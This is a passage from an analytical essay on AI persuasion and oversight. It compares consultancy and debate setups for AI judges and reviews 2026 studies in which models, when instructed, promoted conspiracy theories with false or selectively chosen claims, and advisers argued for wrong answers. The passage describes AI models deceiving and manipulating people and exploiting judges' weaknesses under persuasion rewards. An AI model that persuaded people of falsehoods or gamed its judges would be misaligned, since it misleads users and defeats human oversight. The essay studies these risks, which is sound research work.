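The difference follows from what each arrangement rewards. Half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, so the judge's accuracy is the average of how often correct consultants succeed and how often incorrect ones fail. Suppose correct consultants convince the judge 80% of the time and incorrect ones 50%. Accuracy is then 65%. If optimisation raises these rates to 95% and 85%, accuracy falls to 55%. If consultants were perfectly persuasive, judges would always believe them and accuracy would be 50%.

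In a debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so general skill at persuasion largely cancels out when both debaters are copies of the same model, leaving any advantage that comes from defending the correct answer. Khan and colleagues measured this advantage with Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. They gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. A 200-point lead gives the correct side a 76% chance of winning. The correct side's lead grew as debaters became more persuasive, probably because a stronger debater is better at finding the passage that exposes a false claim.

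The rules of the debate also helped. A program marked quotations that matched the story word for word, and the judge was told to trust only those. Consultants could use the same tool, so verified quotations alone don't protect a judge from a persuasive model. They probably did make the opponent's objections more effective, though. A limit of 150 words per argument also kept debaters from winning by sheer volume, which had made models so persuasive in the political conversations.

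The prosecutor in the Old Bailey game had no opponent and no limit on inventing evidence. Both would be simple to add, because the evidence for each trial is on file and a program could reject any quotation that doesn't match it. This check would make part of the persuasion task verifiable, but it wouldn't stop the prosecutor from leaving out evidence for the defence. The opponent would have to present that evidence.

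Khan and colleagues selected persuasive arguments but didn't train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Their result therefore can't show whether the debater arguing for the true answer would keep its advantage after long reinforcement learning, which could teach both sides to exploit a judge's weaknesses. The questions debated also had clear answers supported by the text of the stories, which isn't true of many political or moral questions.

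### One model arguing for true and false claims

Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested whether the truth has a similar advantage when people talk to a single AI system. Neither repeats the debate test, so both are closer to the consultant's side of that comparison. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade but did not train them with a reward for it.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked to a model that argued for or against it. A fact-checking model classified about 91% of the theories as false. The table gives the average change in belief and the share of the model's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

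| Model | Rise when arguing for (points) | Fall when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o as released | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6 |

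GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it lowered it, with or without its safeguards. If a developer had rewarded it for changing beliefs, it would have received roughly as much reward for persuading people of false conclusions as of true ones. Participants' ratings wouldn't have exposed the problem either. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than those against, and their trust in AI increased more after hearing the arguments for.

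Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two thirds and left the fall in belief almost unchanged. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, GPT-4o failed to do so, and often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to list facts. When it did promote the theory, it still achieved 64% of its usual effect by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A reward that checked each statement separately wouldn't detect this, because true statements can be used to support a false conclusion.

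Some models can resist such instructions without a reminder. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21% of conversations, and participants' belief fell by 14 points, although the model had been instructed to raise it. The experiment shows that a developer can build a capable model that behaves this way, but not how OpenAI did it or whether the behaviour would persist after training for persuasion.

The truth did have some advantages in these experiments. In the first one, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. When a model then corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. Arguments against a theory also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media. But the researchers provided the correction immediately, and someone misled outside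 an experiment may never receive one.

Conspiracy theories are an awkward test because participants can't easily check who is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning questions with known answers, mostly about physics and probability. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the correct answer, and others always argued for the wrong one.

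When participants never learned the correct answers, they were persuaded 48% of the time by advisers who were always wrong and 38% of the time by advisers who were always right. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already confident in their own answer. The researchers deliberately picked questions that people find hard, which may have contributed to this. In a preliminary test, students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so the wrong answer was often the more intuitive one.

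The result changed when participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. They then followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. A developer could also use the correct answer in training, by rewarding the model for changing a listener's belief only when the change is towards that answer. This requires knowing the correct answer in advance, and nobody has one for most of the 707 political issues.
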